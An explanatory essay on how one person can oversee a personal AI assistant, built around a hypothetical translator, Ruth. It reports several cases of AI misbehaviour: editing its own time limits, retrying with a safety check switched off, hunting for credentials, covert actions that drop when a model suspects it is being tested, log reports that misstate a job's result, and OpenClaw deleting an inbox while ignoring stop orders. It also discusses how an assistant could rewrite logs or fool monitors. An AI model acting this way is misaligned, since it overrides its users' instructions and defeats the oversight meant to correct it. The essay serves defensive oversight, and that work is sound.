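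A list of approved commands would help Ruth only with perceiving. It would contain the text of the rule, but not the client's debt or the reply she is going to miss. It would also leave out what the assistant did without needing permission, what it looked for and did not find, and what it assumed. Ruth could read an entirely accurate list and still not know that anything was wrong.

### What a correct result looks like

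To understand an assistant's work, a supervisor has to know what the assistant should produce and how. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer by Passi and Singh published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, describes how hard this can be even for specialists. It draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where a team gives assistants such as Claude Code ordinary research tasks and examines the results.

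In one task, the assistant had to use a video of fruit flies to compare how fast they moved with a small light on and off. The laboratory's method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average those across the group. The assistant instead used a single fly, which had plenty of data, to represent the group. By chance that fly moved at nearly the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The team discovered the shortcut only by auditing the run, which means reconstructing its steps afterwards. The answer was "numerically right but methodologically wrong", and using a different fly could have made the number wrong too.

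Another task was to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as planted or swinging. The lead researcher looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls, and if it doesn't, something has already gone wrong. Passi and Singh offer this as a model for monitoring, since one well-chosen sign is easier to watch than a scrolling log. But the plot does not reveal every error. For example, the programming language Python counts from zero, while MATLAB counts from one. An assistant that overlooks this difference can shift every label by one video frame, and the plot will still look right.

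Ruth could run into the same error with a spreadsheet. If the assistant reads each amount from the row below the correct one, every client will get a polite reminder about another client's debt. She could catch this by checking the amount for one client whose balance she remembers, but not by rereading the emails for tone.

Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues often used two shortcuts when judging results. One was to treat passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One participant thought people could stop reading the code altogether if they reviewed the tests and took full responsibility for them. The fly analysis shows how hard that condition is to meet, because the analysis still passed a test that experts had written.

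The other shortcut was to trust the assistant in unfamiliar territory. One developer had shipped a feature in a language he had not known a month before. He said he had reviewed every line and that they "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two assistants and felt more confident when they agreed, although two models with similar training may well make the same error.

Even a supervisor who knows the field may not have decided what she wants. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, an experimental assistant that works in a web browser. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Daily prices varied, and the three participants who noticed wanted different calculations, based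 on the average price, the highest price or weekends only. Only two participants noticed that the assistant had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price.

Ruth could prevent some of these problems by giving more detailed instructions in advance, which is part of what Passi and Singh call steering. The biologists disagreed about how much detail to give. With minimal instructions, the assistant had to work out the method itself, and in one small trial it did slightly worse. With detailed instructions, it used more computing power, and the scientist writing them had already done much of the thinking. Three or four written requirements per job would be a sensible compromise for Ruth, because she can use the same list to check the result.

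### What the assistant can reach

To predict the consequences of an action, Ruth has to know what her assistant can access. Its access extends beyond the apps she has connected. It can use her password manager, so in effect it can reach her bank, her tax account and every other service whose login she keeps there.

Experienced developers often lack this kind of knowledge too. One participant in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews used an assistant that another team had set up, and he did not think his own team had chosen the model. Others wondered what happened to the data they sent to the assistant, some of which could concern customers. One participant did keep a list of things the assistant must never delete.

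The supervisor also has to know whether the assistant can change the limits set on it. Passi and Singh recount a test of The AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. The testers had set a time limit for each experiment. When experiments ran over it, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Nothing suggests that it was hiding anything. A limit written in a file that the assistant can edit depends on the assistant's cooperation, whether it means harm or only wants to finish the task.

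Ruth can find out most of what she needs without technical knowledge. Her mail provider and many of her other services have a page that lists the programs with access to her account, and the password manager lists its logins. If she checks these lists once a month, she may find permissions she granted for one afternoon and forgot.

### How it fails, and how it reports success

A supervisor who knows how an assistant tends to fail knows where to check for errors. Magentic-UI often guessed when it could not find information. In six attempts at the aquarium task, it could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. When participants asked it for every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, it mostly failed to scroll down to the section that listed them, so it returned an incomplete list that looked finished. Ten of the 12 completed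 attempts at the aquarium task and five of the ten attempts at the recipe task ended with a wrong answer.

The easiest task, putting a pizza in an online shopping cart, went wrong in only one of nine attempts. In that attempt, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order, and the assistant's log recorded that the cart held all three items. The participant believed the log, but the cart held only two. A glance at the cart would have revealed the error, which someone who checks only the log cannot discover.

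Developers also described a weakness in long sessions. One said that after half an hour to an hour the assistant began doing things he had not asked for. Another had seen it make an important technical decision, forget it, and decide the same matter differently hours later. Newer assistants can work for much longer than those of 2025, so the half-hour figure is probably out of date. It still makes sense to check the end of a long job more carefully than the beginning, and to compare decisions that ought to agree.

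Several participants thought that familiarity with an assistant helped them predict its mistakes. That may be true of mistakes they have seen before, but *Looks Fine to Me* found no such benefit for silent defects, and an update to the model can make old experience misleading.

### How its account differs from what it did

Ruth learns most of what the assistant has done from the assistant itself, because the full record is usually too long to read. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating AI agents asked to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper, and few people would read all of that to check the names of two cities.

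Instead of reading all the work, many of the developers in the interviews coped by reading the plan and assuming that the assistant had followed it. Others skimmed the assistant's summary of its changes and its reasons for making them. Neither approach can reveal whether the work differs from the plan or the assistant's account of it. One developer estimated that 10% of the time, the assistant was wrong about why it had done something, and said that it sounded just as confident when it was wrong.

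Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether a better record would help. They asked 12 people to judge whether finished answers from Magentic-UI were correct. Participants used three kinds of summary and could always open the full record.

| Summary | What it shows | Wrong answers recognised | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The steps in order | 39% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A short justification, linked to screenshots | 52% | 6.5 minutes |
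| Specification | A checklist of requirements, and the assumptions the assistant made | 65% | 8.7 minutes |

This ranking is tentative because the percentages correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, and each summary came with different questions. The participants' reasons for their mistakes are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they most often said that the assistant's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake more likely, because a sensible sequence of steps looks the same whether or not the assistant carried out each step properly.

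The researchers then added the checklist and assumptions to the full record and tested the result on 12 new people. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary record and 77% with the new display, a difference well within the range of chance. The published averages imply that people recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers in both conditions. The whole gain came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the ordinary record.

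The new display seemed to save time. People who recognised a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But those who missed one were more confident in their mistake, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. The study was too small to measure either effect precisely. Participants could also use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays.

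The confidence may have come from the green ticks. The researchers drew up the checklist from the assistant's own record, so the display showed a tick whenever the assistant had recorded a requirement as met, even if it hadn't been. A checklist is still worth having, but Ruth should write the requirements herself and tick them off after checking her sent folder or bank statement.

### Whether explanations can fill the gap

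Ruth could ask the assistant why it did something, and she might be able to read its reasoning trace, the text a model writes to work through a problem before it acts. Passi and Singh consider such text a poor substitute for reliable records, because it can be incomplete, inaccurate or deceptive in ways that are hard to detect.

Training may make a model's explanations more convincing without making its work better. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in an early experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. People who had a few minutes to check each answer approved more of the model's answers after this training than before, although the answers were not correct more often. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24% for questions about a long text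 and by 18% for programming problems.

That result now looks doubtful. Other researchers reviewed the code and reported bugs that had made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they fixed these bugs in one of the experiments, they did not find the effect. The general worry does have some support from a commercial product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users excessively, and partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This is a case of the informed oversight problem, in which training rewards whatever the overseer overrates. But flattering people is different from persuading them that faulty work is sound, and neither episode shows how often today's assistants do the latter.

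Reasoning traces have also lost some of their value as evidence. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its models' traces had become less reliable to monitor. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of jobs go wrong, and that a warning sign appears in the traces of 60% of those jobs and 1% of the jobs that go well. A warning sign then raises the probability of trouble from 5% to 76%, and a clean trace lowers it to about 2%. If only 20% of the bad jobs leave a warning sign, finding one still means a 51% chance of trouble, but a clean trace lowers the probability only to about 4%. Ruth should therefore take a warning sign seriously but give a clean trace little weight.

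### Whether it behaves the same when nobody is watching

An assistant that behaves well under supervision may behave worse without it. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI measured how often OpenAI's models took covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that mattered to a task. After they trained the models not to do this, the rate for one model, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and did so more often after the training. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers strengthened that belief and more common when they weakened it. Part of the improvement may therefore have depended on the models suspecting a test.

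The researchers designed the situations to provoke covert actions, so the percentages don't measure how often an ordinary assistant would take them. But the results show that a supervisor can learn less than she thinks from a trial run, or from an afternoon of watching the assistant when it can tell she is watching.

Ruth gets better evidence by checking ordinary jobs that she picks only after they are finished, but this evidence builds up slowly. Suppose her assistant misbehaves in 2% of the jobs nobody watches. If she checks one of those jobs a week and catches misbehavior 39% of the time, as in the coding study, she has about a one in three chance of noticing any misbehavior within a year. A year of clean spot checks is therefore reassuring about frequent misconduct, but it is only weak evidence against misconduct this rare.

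### Having the assistant teach its supervisor

*Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Schulman, 2023), a short talk by one of OpenAI's founders, proposed making the AI responsible for its supervisor's understanding. Before any consequential action, such as firing someone or making a large enough transaction, the AI would have to ask a person for approval. She would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just press "OK". The AI might first have to teach her the background and then quiz her on it. Schulman thought people could start working on this immediately, because an assistant ought to ask before it spends money or gives login details to another site.

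A supervisor can answer an approval prompt without reading the action, but a quiz about the action would be hard to answer that way. A quiz could also lead the supervisor from perceiving the action to projecting its effects. A good question for Ruth before she approved the mail rule would have been "Where will this client's next reply go?"

Schulman himself called the idea deeply flawed. He expected strong pressure to abandon it because it slows things down. He was more worried that regulators would use it to stop AI from doing work it should be able to do. He compared this to the New York subway, which he said still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. The delay alone would be a problem for Ruth, because if each lesson and quiz took four minutes, 15 emails a day would add an hour to her day.

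The proposal also assumes the AI can be trusted. Schulman was discussing systems that do basically what people intend, and the model itself would enforce the rule. A misaligned assistant would choose what to teach, write the questions and mark the answers, so Ruth could get full marks for learning a false account. This might turn out like the checklist experiment, in which people using a display based on the assistant's own claims found no more errors than before and felt surer of the ones they missed.

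The quiz would be safer if the assistant did not write it. Ordinary software could hold an email and ask Ruth who the recipient is and what the attachment contains, then compare her answers with the address book and the file. She would answer before seeing the assistant's explanation. Schulman offered a preliminary idea and no results. A proper test would mix false explanations with true ones and count how many people pass the quiz and then approve a harmful action.

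### Questions to answer without asking the assistant

Ruth needs to be able to answer some questions about her own affairs from her own knowledge, or from a source that the assistant did not write and cannot alter. She does not have to understand how a language model works.

| Question | Where Ruth can look |
|---|---|
| What is the right answer in one case that I already know? | Her memory or her own accounts |
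| Which services could the assistant open today? | The logins in the password manager, and each service's list of connected programs |
| What may it do without asking me, and can it change that setting itself? | The permission settings |
| What did it send, pay, change or delete? | The sent folder, the bank statement and the files themselves |
| What did it guess or leave out? | The source it should have used, such as the client's contract |
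| What will keep happening now that the job is finished? | Mail rules, scheduled tasks and shared folders |
| Which steps can I still undo, and for how long? | Her backups and the bank's rules on cancelling payments |
| When did I last check a job that I had not planned to check? | Her diary |

If she cannot answer one of these questions about a permission she has granted, she should withdraw the permission until she can.

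## When the assistant controls the supervisor's own devices

Most of the ways Ruth could check her assistant's work go through her laptop, where the assistant also works. If she begins to worry about the contract that went to a stranger, she can look at the screen, read the assistant's log, search her mail for a security alert, ask the assistant what happened, or order it to stop. All five depend on the laptop, which the assistant has permission to change.

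On most days the records on the supervisor's devices will be accurate, because the assistant has no reason to interfere with them. But if it ever worked against her, they could look the same, so she can't use them to tell whether it is doing so. She needs an independent record, meaning a log or observation that the assistant can neither alter nor suppress. How many of these she has depends on how much privileged access she has granted the assistant, meaning permission to read, change or control things on a device that an ordinary program could not.

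### What each permission takes away

The table shows what Ruth loses at each level of access. It describes what each permission would allow, and the assistant may do far less than that.

| What the assistant can do | What is no longer independent | What Ruth can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Read her mail and files | Surprise checks that she has planned in writing, and security codes that arrive by mail | The contents of her mail and files, which it cannot change |
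| Act in a browser where she is signed in | The sent folder, and the alert settings of every site she is signed in to | Records that a site does not let its customers edit, such as bank statements |
| Run commands as Ruth | Her files, the assistant's logs and settings, desktop notifications, and any backup that her user account can change | System logs and security software that only an administrator can change |
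| Use administrator rights | Everything the laptop stores or displays, including its security software and any stop button on the screen | Other devices, and records that other companies keep |
| Control her phone, or a cloud account that the phone and laptop share | Approval prompts, messages and alerts on the phone, and files and backups in that account | Devices and accounts with separate logins, paper, and people she can talk to in person |

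Even if the assistant only reads what is on the supervisor's devices and changes nothing, the supervisor can no longer use them to plan checks in secret. If Ruth emails her accountant that she will go through the March reminders on Thursday, the assistant can know this beforehand. It also learns private things about her that it could use as leverage.

The assistant could skip levels. It may be able to use Ruth's password manager to sign in to the account her phone uses, which would put it in the last row of the table even if it had never had administrator rights.

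### Why a clean log may prove nothing

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the assistant misbehaved during a job, and Ruth reads a record of the job and finds nothing wrong. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it misbehaved is now

P(bad | clean) = P(bad) × P(clean | bad) / [P(bad) × P(clean | bad) + P(good) × P(clean | good)].

Take an independent record first. It looks clean in 98% of the jobs that went well, with a stray oddity in the rest. It also looks clean in 20% of the bad jobs, because no record captures everything. Then

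(0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.98) = 0.010 / 0.941 ≈ 1%.

Now take a record that the assistant can rewrite, and suppose it does so whenever it has misbehaved. The record looks clean in 98% of the bad jobs as well:

(0.05 × 0.98) / (0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.98) = 5%.

The 0.98 cancels out, so the log leaves Ruth's estimate at 5%. Reading it more carefully or keeping ten such logs would not change that.

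That is the extreme case. An assistant might rewrite the record after only some of its misdeeds, and then a clean log is still worth something:

| Share of bad jobs after which the assistant rewrites the record | Chance of misbehaviour after a clean record |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1% |
| One in ten | 1.5% |
| Half | 3.1% |
| All | 5.0% |

If assistants rarely rewrite logs, the log on the laptop is almost as informative as an independent one. But Ruth doesn't know how rare rewriting is, and an assistant would probably do it after the jobs she most needs to hear about. A clean log is therefore good evidence that the assistant didn't blunder, but poor evidence that it didn't deliberately misbehave.

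The laptop's log becomes more useful once the supervisor can compare it with another record, such as the bank's statement. Suppose the two disagree after 30% of jobs in which the assistant misbehaved and, because of delays or time zones, after 1% of jobs in which it didn't. A disagreement would then raise the probability of misbehaviour from 5% to 61%.

### Where the idea comes from

Computer scientists knew about this difficulty long before there were AI assistants. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes an altered compiler, the tool that translates the code people write into code a machine can run. The altered compiler added a backdoor to the login program and passed the alteration on to new versions of the compiler. Someone could have read every line of the written code for both programs without finding either change.

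Thompson's lecture shows that an inspection is only as reliable as the tools used for it. He added that tampering is harder to find the lower in the machine it is done. If Ruth installs a program on her laptop to check the assistant's logs, she has to consider what the assistant can do to that program.

Thompson's own moral was that you can't trust code you did not totally create yourself. Nobody can live by that. Ruth, for example, did not write her operating system or her bank's software. She is better off than Thompson's victims, because he altered the tool before anyone thought to inspect it, whereas her assistant arrived on a system that another company built, with whatever permissions she gave it. David A. Wheeler later worked out a countermeasure that uses a second, independently developed compiler to check the first. Coffee (2004), in *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections*, took a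 more practical lesson from the lecture, which is to surround important systems with independent technical and procedural limits on what they can do.

A second source is the Orange Book, the US Department of Defense's 1985 criteria for grading secure computers. From the middle grades upward, a system had to offer a "trusted path", a direct connection between the user and the protected core of the system. At the lowest of these grades, the path was for logging in, and only the user could open it. Higher grades required a path that nobody could mistake for any other, so that untrusted software could not imitate it. Windows uses a descendant of the trusted path when it requires Ctrl+Alt+Delete before a password. The operating system itself handles those keys, so an ordinary program cannot respond to them with a false login screen.

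We can use the trusted path as a standard for approval prompts. The operating system, or other software outside the assistant's control, should display the proposed action and receive Ruth's answer. If the assistant supplies the description, she may approve something other than what the assistant then does. The same criteria required systems to protect their audit records from modification, and the middle grades separated the jobs of operating and administering the machine.

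But a trusted path protects the user only while the core is intact, and an assistant with administrator rights may be able to change the core. The criteria were also explicitly directed at standalone computers, as Schaefer notes in the retrospective *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* Ruth supervises the assistant across a laptop, a phone and services from several companies, which share no core. Even where a trusted path works, it guarantees only where a message comes from. Windows could accurately show her that the assistant wants to send a file without indicating that the file is confidential.

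*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), uses a thought experiment about a diamond in a vault. An AI operates the vault's defences, and people judge its plans by the camera footage it predicts. The footage would look the same whether the diamond was safe or a thief had taken it and tampered with a camera so that it still showed a diamond. The AI's prediction may rest on information about the tampering, and the report's question is how to train the AI to tell people about it.

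More cameras make deception harder without ruling it out. Training the AI on questions whose answers people already know doesn't guarantee honesty either. An AI that reports what is in the vault will give the same answers as one that reports what people would conclude from the footage, as long as those conclusions are correct. Their answers differ only when the footage misleads people, and then nobody can tell which answer is right. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

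ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests asking whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason, that light is bouncing off an undisturbed diamond. If a thief swaps in a perfect replica between two frames, the camera shows the same picture for a different reason. To apply this to an AI's predictions, researchers would need a way to explain how the model arrives at them, and ARC thought there was a good chance that finding such explanations would be impossible.

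Ruth can ask the same question without solving the research problem. Her phone shows that the reminders have gone out. Normally, it would show this because her mail provider had accepted and delivered them, and she can test this by asking a client whether his arrived.

ARC deliberately studies the worst case, an AI that might deceive every sensor in ways no human could follow. Ruth's assistant is far from that case, because it can't alter a client's inbox or the bank's ledger. The vault example shows that extra sensors aren't a complete defense against an arbitrarily capable system, but it doesn't show how well they work against today's systems. One reply is to harden the sensors until deceiving them is more difficult than guarding the diamond. I think that is the right target for Ruth too. Sending the reminders should be much easier for the assistant than faking every sign of having sent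 them.

### What OpenClaw can reach by default

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant. On the owner's computer, a program called the Gateway holds the settings, credentials and connections to chat apps. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the assistant can run commands on that computer without approval prompts by default, and this is intentional. Sandboxing is also off by default, according to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*.

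OpenClaw stores the transcript of each session on the same computer's disk and warns that any program or user with access to the files can read them. If the owner pairs a Mac with the Gateway, the Gateway can also run commands on that Mac. The owner approves the pairing once. The Mac has its own settings for approving individual commands, but by default these let commands run without the owner's approval.

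According to the documentation, owners should treat anyone who can change the Gateway's settings files as a trusted operator. On a default installation, an assistant that runs commands as the owner can usually change those files, so under this rule it counts as an operator the owner trusts completely.

OpenClaw's *Security* nevertheless describes the defaults as conservative, which is fair where strangers are concerned. On an ordinary installation, the Gateway accepts connections only from its own computer. In most chat apps, a stranger who writes to the assistant gets a pairing code instead of an answer. Some exceptions are documented, such as the prepackaged version for servers. But these defaults do little to protect the owner from the assistant itself.

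Many owners also lack protection against outsiders. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) found 21,639 installations exposed to the public internet on 31 January 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the security company SecurityScorecard counted 40,214 soon afterwards, judged 63% of the deployments it observed vulnerable, and linked 549 of the exposed installations to earlier breaches. longform.social cites a Censys figure of 63,070 for the end of March. These counts don't measure break-ins, and longform.social points out that they differ because the companies measure different things.

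For a supervisor, the worst consequence of such a break-in may be that the intruder can change what she sees. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' security by attacking them with their permission. He warned that an outsider who takes over an exposed installation can read the owner's credentials and months of private messages, and can also "manipulate what the human sees". The owner would then be misled even if the assistant were perfectly aligned. Anyone watching the traffic might also miss the attack, because the assistant acts with legitimate authority and malicious activity can appear normal (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

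A person can become a supervisor without knowing it. According to Krebs on Security, an attack on the AI coding tool Cline in early 2026 installed OpenClaw with full access on thousands of systems without their owners' consent.

### How makers separate the assistant from the user

OpenClaw's strictest advice is for assistants that a company team shares. It recommends running the assistant on a dedicated machine, or in a virtual machine or container (sealed-off areas within a computer), with its own user account, browser profile and online accounts. The advice also rules out signing that system in to a personal Apple or Google account or a personal password manager, because doing so would undo the separation. Ruth works alone, but she has broken the last rule and would benefit from following the others. James Wilson, a technology editor quoted by Krebs on Security, won't use such assistants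 without a virtual machine, an isolated network and a strict firewall. He suspects that many people just install them on their laptops.

OpenClaw also offers "cloud workers", which do coding work on a throwaway remote machine. According to OpenClaw, that machine holds only credentials that expire after ten minutes, and the lasting transcript stays with the Gateway. The record is therefore kept on a different machine from the one doing the work, but the owner still has to protect the Gateway.

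In late 2025 Microsoft introduced an experimental Windows feature called the agent workspace, in which an assistant works in a separate session, under its own account, while the user carries on in hers. The feature was off by default and only an administrator could turn it on. Microsoft's stated principles for it include that people should be able to observe what an agent does and distinguish it from what the user does. This would help Ruth a good deal, because if the assistant works under her name, a log entry that reads "Ruth deleted this folder" could mean that either she or the assistant deleted it.

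However, a separate account restricts the assistant only as much as its permissions do. The workspace was meant to let an assistant use common folders such as Documents and Downloads, and Ruth keeps her clients' contracts in Documents.

OpenAI instead makes the user watch the assistant on sensitive sites. Its browser assistant Operator, released in January 2025, had a "watch mode" for sites such as email, which paused the assistant if the user became inactive or left the page. In OpenAI's Atlas browser, launched that October, the assistant also pauses on certain sites, such as banking sites, to make sure the user is watching. At launch, it could not reach other apps or the computer's files, and the user could run it without her logins.

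Watch mode addresses a real problem, because a supervisor who has left the room catches nothing. But software can detect only that the page is open and the user is active, and the coding study suggested that activity is a poor measure of attention. Watch mode also doesn't make the screen independent of the assistant. In Atlas, the screen is worth watching because of the other restriction, which keeps the assistant out of the rest of the computer.

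### Defences and their costs

The most complete defence is a device the assistant has never had access to. An old phone will do if Ruth gives it its own account, has never signed it in to the account her laptop uses, and keeps its login out of the password manager. She has to keep it charged and updated, and it should have its own data connection, or at least be able to reach her bank without going through the laptop. The main risk is that she signs in to her usual account for convenience, perhaps to fetch a photograph, because doing so even once links the two devices again.

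A clean phone is also no use if it only displays what the laptop sends it. Ruth needs **records that go straight to an account the assistant cannot enter**. Ideally the bank or mail provider sends them there directly, because the assistant can change a forwarding rule in Ruth's own mailbox. The receiving account should accept new entries without letting the sender edit old ones. It should also get a short message every day, even when nothing has happened, so that Ruth can tell whether there was no activity or the records stopped arriving.

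If every outgoing email is copied to a second account, her clients' contracts can leak from there too. Some clients may forbid such copies. For most purposes she could keep only the recipient, the time and the name of the attachment, which would have been enough to discover that the contract had gone astray. She also has to read the records. If she opens the archive only once a year, she can use it to settle arguments about what happened, but she won't notice problems any sooner.

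**Narrow and expiring credentials** limit how much a supervisor has to watch. Ruth could give the assistant its own login, which lets it only read her calendar, save emails as drafts and open one folder. An expiry date on the login ends this access even if she forgets to withdraw it. A separate login also means that each service's records distinguish the assistant's actions from hers.

Many services do not offer such fine-grained permissions. Where they do, setting them up takes Ruth an afternoon she had hoped to save. A job also stops partway through if its credentials expire, so a three-hour job needs 18 credentials if each lasts ten minutes. If Ruth had to approve each one, she would soon approve them without reading. If software renews them instead, the assistant must not be able to control that software. Short-lived credentials also don't prevent harm that takes only a moment, such as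 sending a damaging email.

The last defence is **a second person who receives alerts**, such as Ruth's accountant. The alerts should be few, or he will stop reading them. They could cover a new program gaining access to her mailbox, a new forwarding rule, a payment above some limit, and repeated attempts by the assistant to take blocked actions. Anthropic's auto mode similarly stops the model and hands the matter to the user after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. In Ruth's case, the alert should go directly to the accountant, who should ring her on a number he already has.

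Having a second person watch the assistant means the supervisor gives up some privacy and has to ask a favour. He knows less than she does about what she asked the assistant to do, so he will raise more false alarms. Two people can also easily watch less well than one if each assumes the other is doing it. They should agree beforehand which of them acts on an alert, and how.

None of this protects the mail that Ruth has let the assistant handle. Krebs on Security cites the programmer Simon Willison's warning that an assistant that has private data, reads material from strangers and can send messages out is vulnerable to theft of that data, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". The assistant would still have all three on a separate machine if it had access to Ruth's mailbox. Separation preserves her evidence of a theft, but she has to remove some of the assistant's access to prevent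 one.

### The objection that most failures are innocent

All this may seem excessive for a translator with unpaid invoices, since most problems with assistants are misreading and overreach. An assistant that means no harm also has no reason to falsify a log.

Actual incidents give this objection a lot of support. Anthropic tuned auto mode to address overeager help and honest mistakes because it had examples of both. Its internal incident log included one assistant that deleted shared work after misreading an instruction, another that uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third that tried to change a live database. Anthropic wrote at the time that it did not see misalignment in practice, though it has since classified the Mythos 5 episode as misalignment.

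The arithmetic also supports the objection. If the assistant rewrites the log after only one bad job in ten, a clean log on the laptop lowers the chance of misbehaviour to 1.5%, compared with 1.1% for a clean independent log. Ruth should therefore start with the log she has and good backups. If the worst the assistant could do is misfile her holiday photographs, a second phone isn't worth buying.

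But an assistant can spoil the evidence without being hostile. In one of Anthropic's examples, a safety check stopped an assistant from releasing some software, and the assistant tried again with the check switched off. In another, a login failed partway through a task, and the assistant began searching settings files for other credentials without asking. Auto mode's rules against disabling logging and changing the assistant's own permissions apply whatever the motive. Ruth's assistant might delete old logs because she asked it to free some disk space, or mute her alerts because she complained about interruptions, and she would lose the same evidence as if it were hiding something.

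The precautions are also useful for reasons other than misalignment. An independent copy of Ruth's records helps if a thief takes the laptop or the disk fails. Narrow credentials limit what an outsider can do with a stolen login as well as what the assistant can do with a valid one. For most people, misalignment need not be the main reason to take these precautions. It matters most as a reason where a single action could ruin somebody, because Ruth can't safely wait to learn from experience how common misalignment is.

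### Ruth's phone

Ruth thought of her phone as a way to monitor the laptop. But the phone is signed in to the same account as the laptop, and the assistant has the logins in her password manager, so she can't treat the phone as a separate device. How much the assistant could change on the phone remotely depends on the phone's maker and on whether the password manager holds that account's login. Even if the assistant changes nothing on the phone, the information it displays comes from different sources.

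| What she can do from the train | Where the information comes from | Is it independent? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the message that the reminders have gone out | The assistant, through the laptop | No |
| Look in the sent folder | The mail provider, but from a mailbox the assistant can change | No |
| Look at payments in the bank's app | The bank | Yes for payments already made, if the assistant does not control the phone |
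| Ring a client and ask | The client | Yes, if she has the number from somewhere other than her synchronised contacts |

The supervisor's order to stop takes the same route as the first message. When an assistant was deleting the inbox of Summer Yue of Meta, she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

She can make the most valuable change for free, by taking the password manager away from the assistant and giving it separate logins for the two or three services it needs. She should then change the passwords it has been able to see, starting with her mail, her bank and the account that her phone and laptop share. This is safer on the old phone from her desk drawer, once she has wiped it and given it a new account, because an assistant with enough access to the laptop could also learn any new passwords she enters there.

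Next she should move the assistant into its own user account on the laptop, without administrator rights, and put only the invoices, not the contracts, in a folder it can open. It can draft reminders, which she approves in her own account after checking the address.

To keep a record of what is sent, Ruth could pay for a business mail service that archives outgoing mail and lets only an administrator change the archive. She would be the administrator and would keep that login only on the old phone and on paper. The archive would have shown her that the contract had been sent, when, and to which address, even if the sent folder had been empty. That would have been enough to warn the client the same day. It would not have stopped the contract from being sent or shown whether the cause was an error, an attacker or the assistant itself. She would also pay a little more each month, have another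 account to keep secure, and have to remember to check a phone she otherwise never uses.

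## Stopping the assistant and resisting its influence

Noticing a problem helps only if Ruth can act on it. She may be too slow, her order to stop may not reach the software doing the damage, or the assistant may talk her out of giving the order.

### What each second costs

Four things have to happen before harm ends. Ruth notices the problem, decides to stop the assistant and delivers the order, and then the order takes effect. If the assistant does harm at a steady rate,

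harm ≈ rate × (noticing + deciding + delivery + taking effect).

Suppose the assistant deletes four emails a second. Ruth takes 20 seconds to notice, 10 to decide and 5 to send the order, and the software takes another 10 to act on it. The total delay is 45 seconds, so she loses about 4 × 45 = 180 emails.

Whether it takes longer to notice a problem or to stop the assistant varies from case to case. AISI's staff took three days to learn what Mythos 5 was doing and about an hour to end it, so a faster stop would have helped them very little. Someone watching the screen may notice within seconds and then spend most of her time getting the stop order through.

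Slowing the assistant's actions helps as much as reducing the delay in stopping it. In *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law makes dangerous machines stoppable, Perez (2026) points out that no rule can shorten the time a train needs to brake, but a speed limit can keep its brakes adequate. Ruth's mail provider could limit the assistant to ten deletions a minute. She would then lose seven or eight emails in the same 45 seconds instead of 180, though a legitimate clear-out of 3,000 messages would take five hours.

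None of this helps with harm done in a single step, such as sending a client's contract to a stranger.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw on a Mac mini to sort her mail. It had worked for weeks on a test inbox, according to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026). Yue then gave it her real inbox. She told it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026).

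The real inbox was much larger. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session exceeds that limit, the software replaces the earlier part with a shorter version, a step called compaction. Yue wrote that during compaction, her assistant lost the instruction to wait. It then began deleting emails.

According to Willison's description of Yue's screenshots, she asked the assistant at 6:00 pm to describe what it was doing. She then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The assistant carried on, at one point with a command to move everything older than 15 February to the trash unless it was on a list of messages to keep. Krebs on Security recounts that Yue could not stop it from her phone and ran to the Mac mini. Tom's Hardware reports that she killed the processes there.

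Accounts differ on how much she lost:

| Account | What the assistant deleted |
|---|---|
| Goldman | Her entire inbox |
| The researcher Kate Crawford, quoted by Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* | Her entire inbox |
| Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* | Hundreds of emails |
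| Dataconomy | More than 200 emails |
| AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) | It "attempted to delete" emails |

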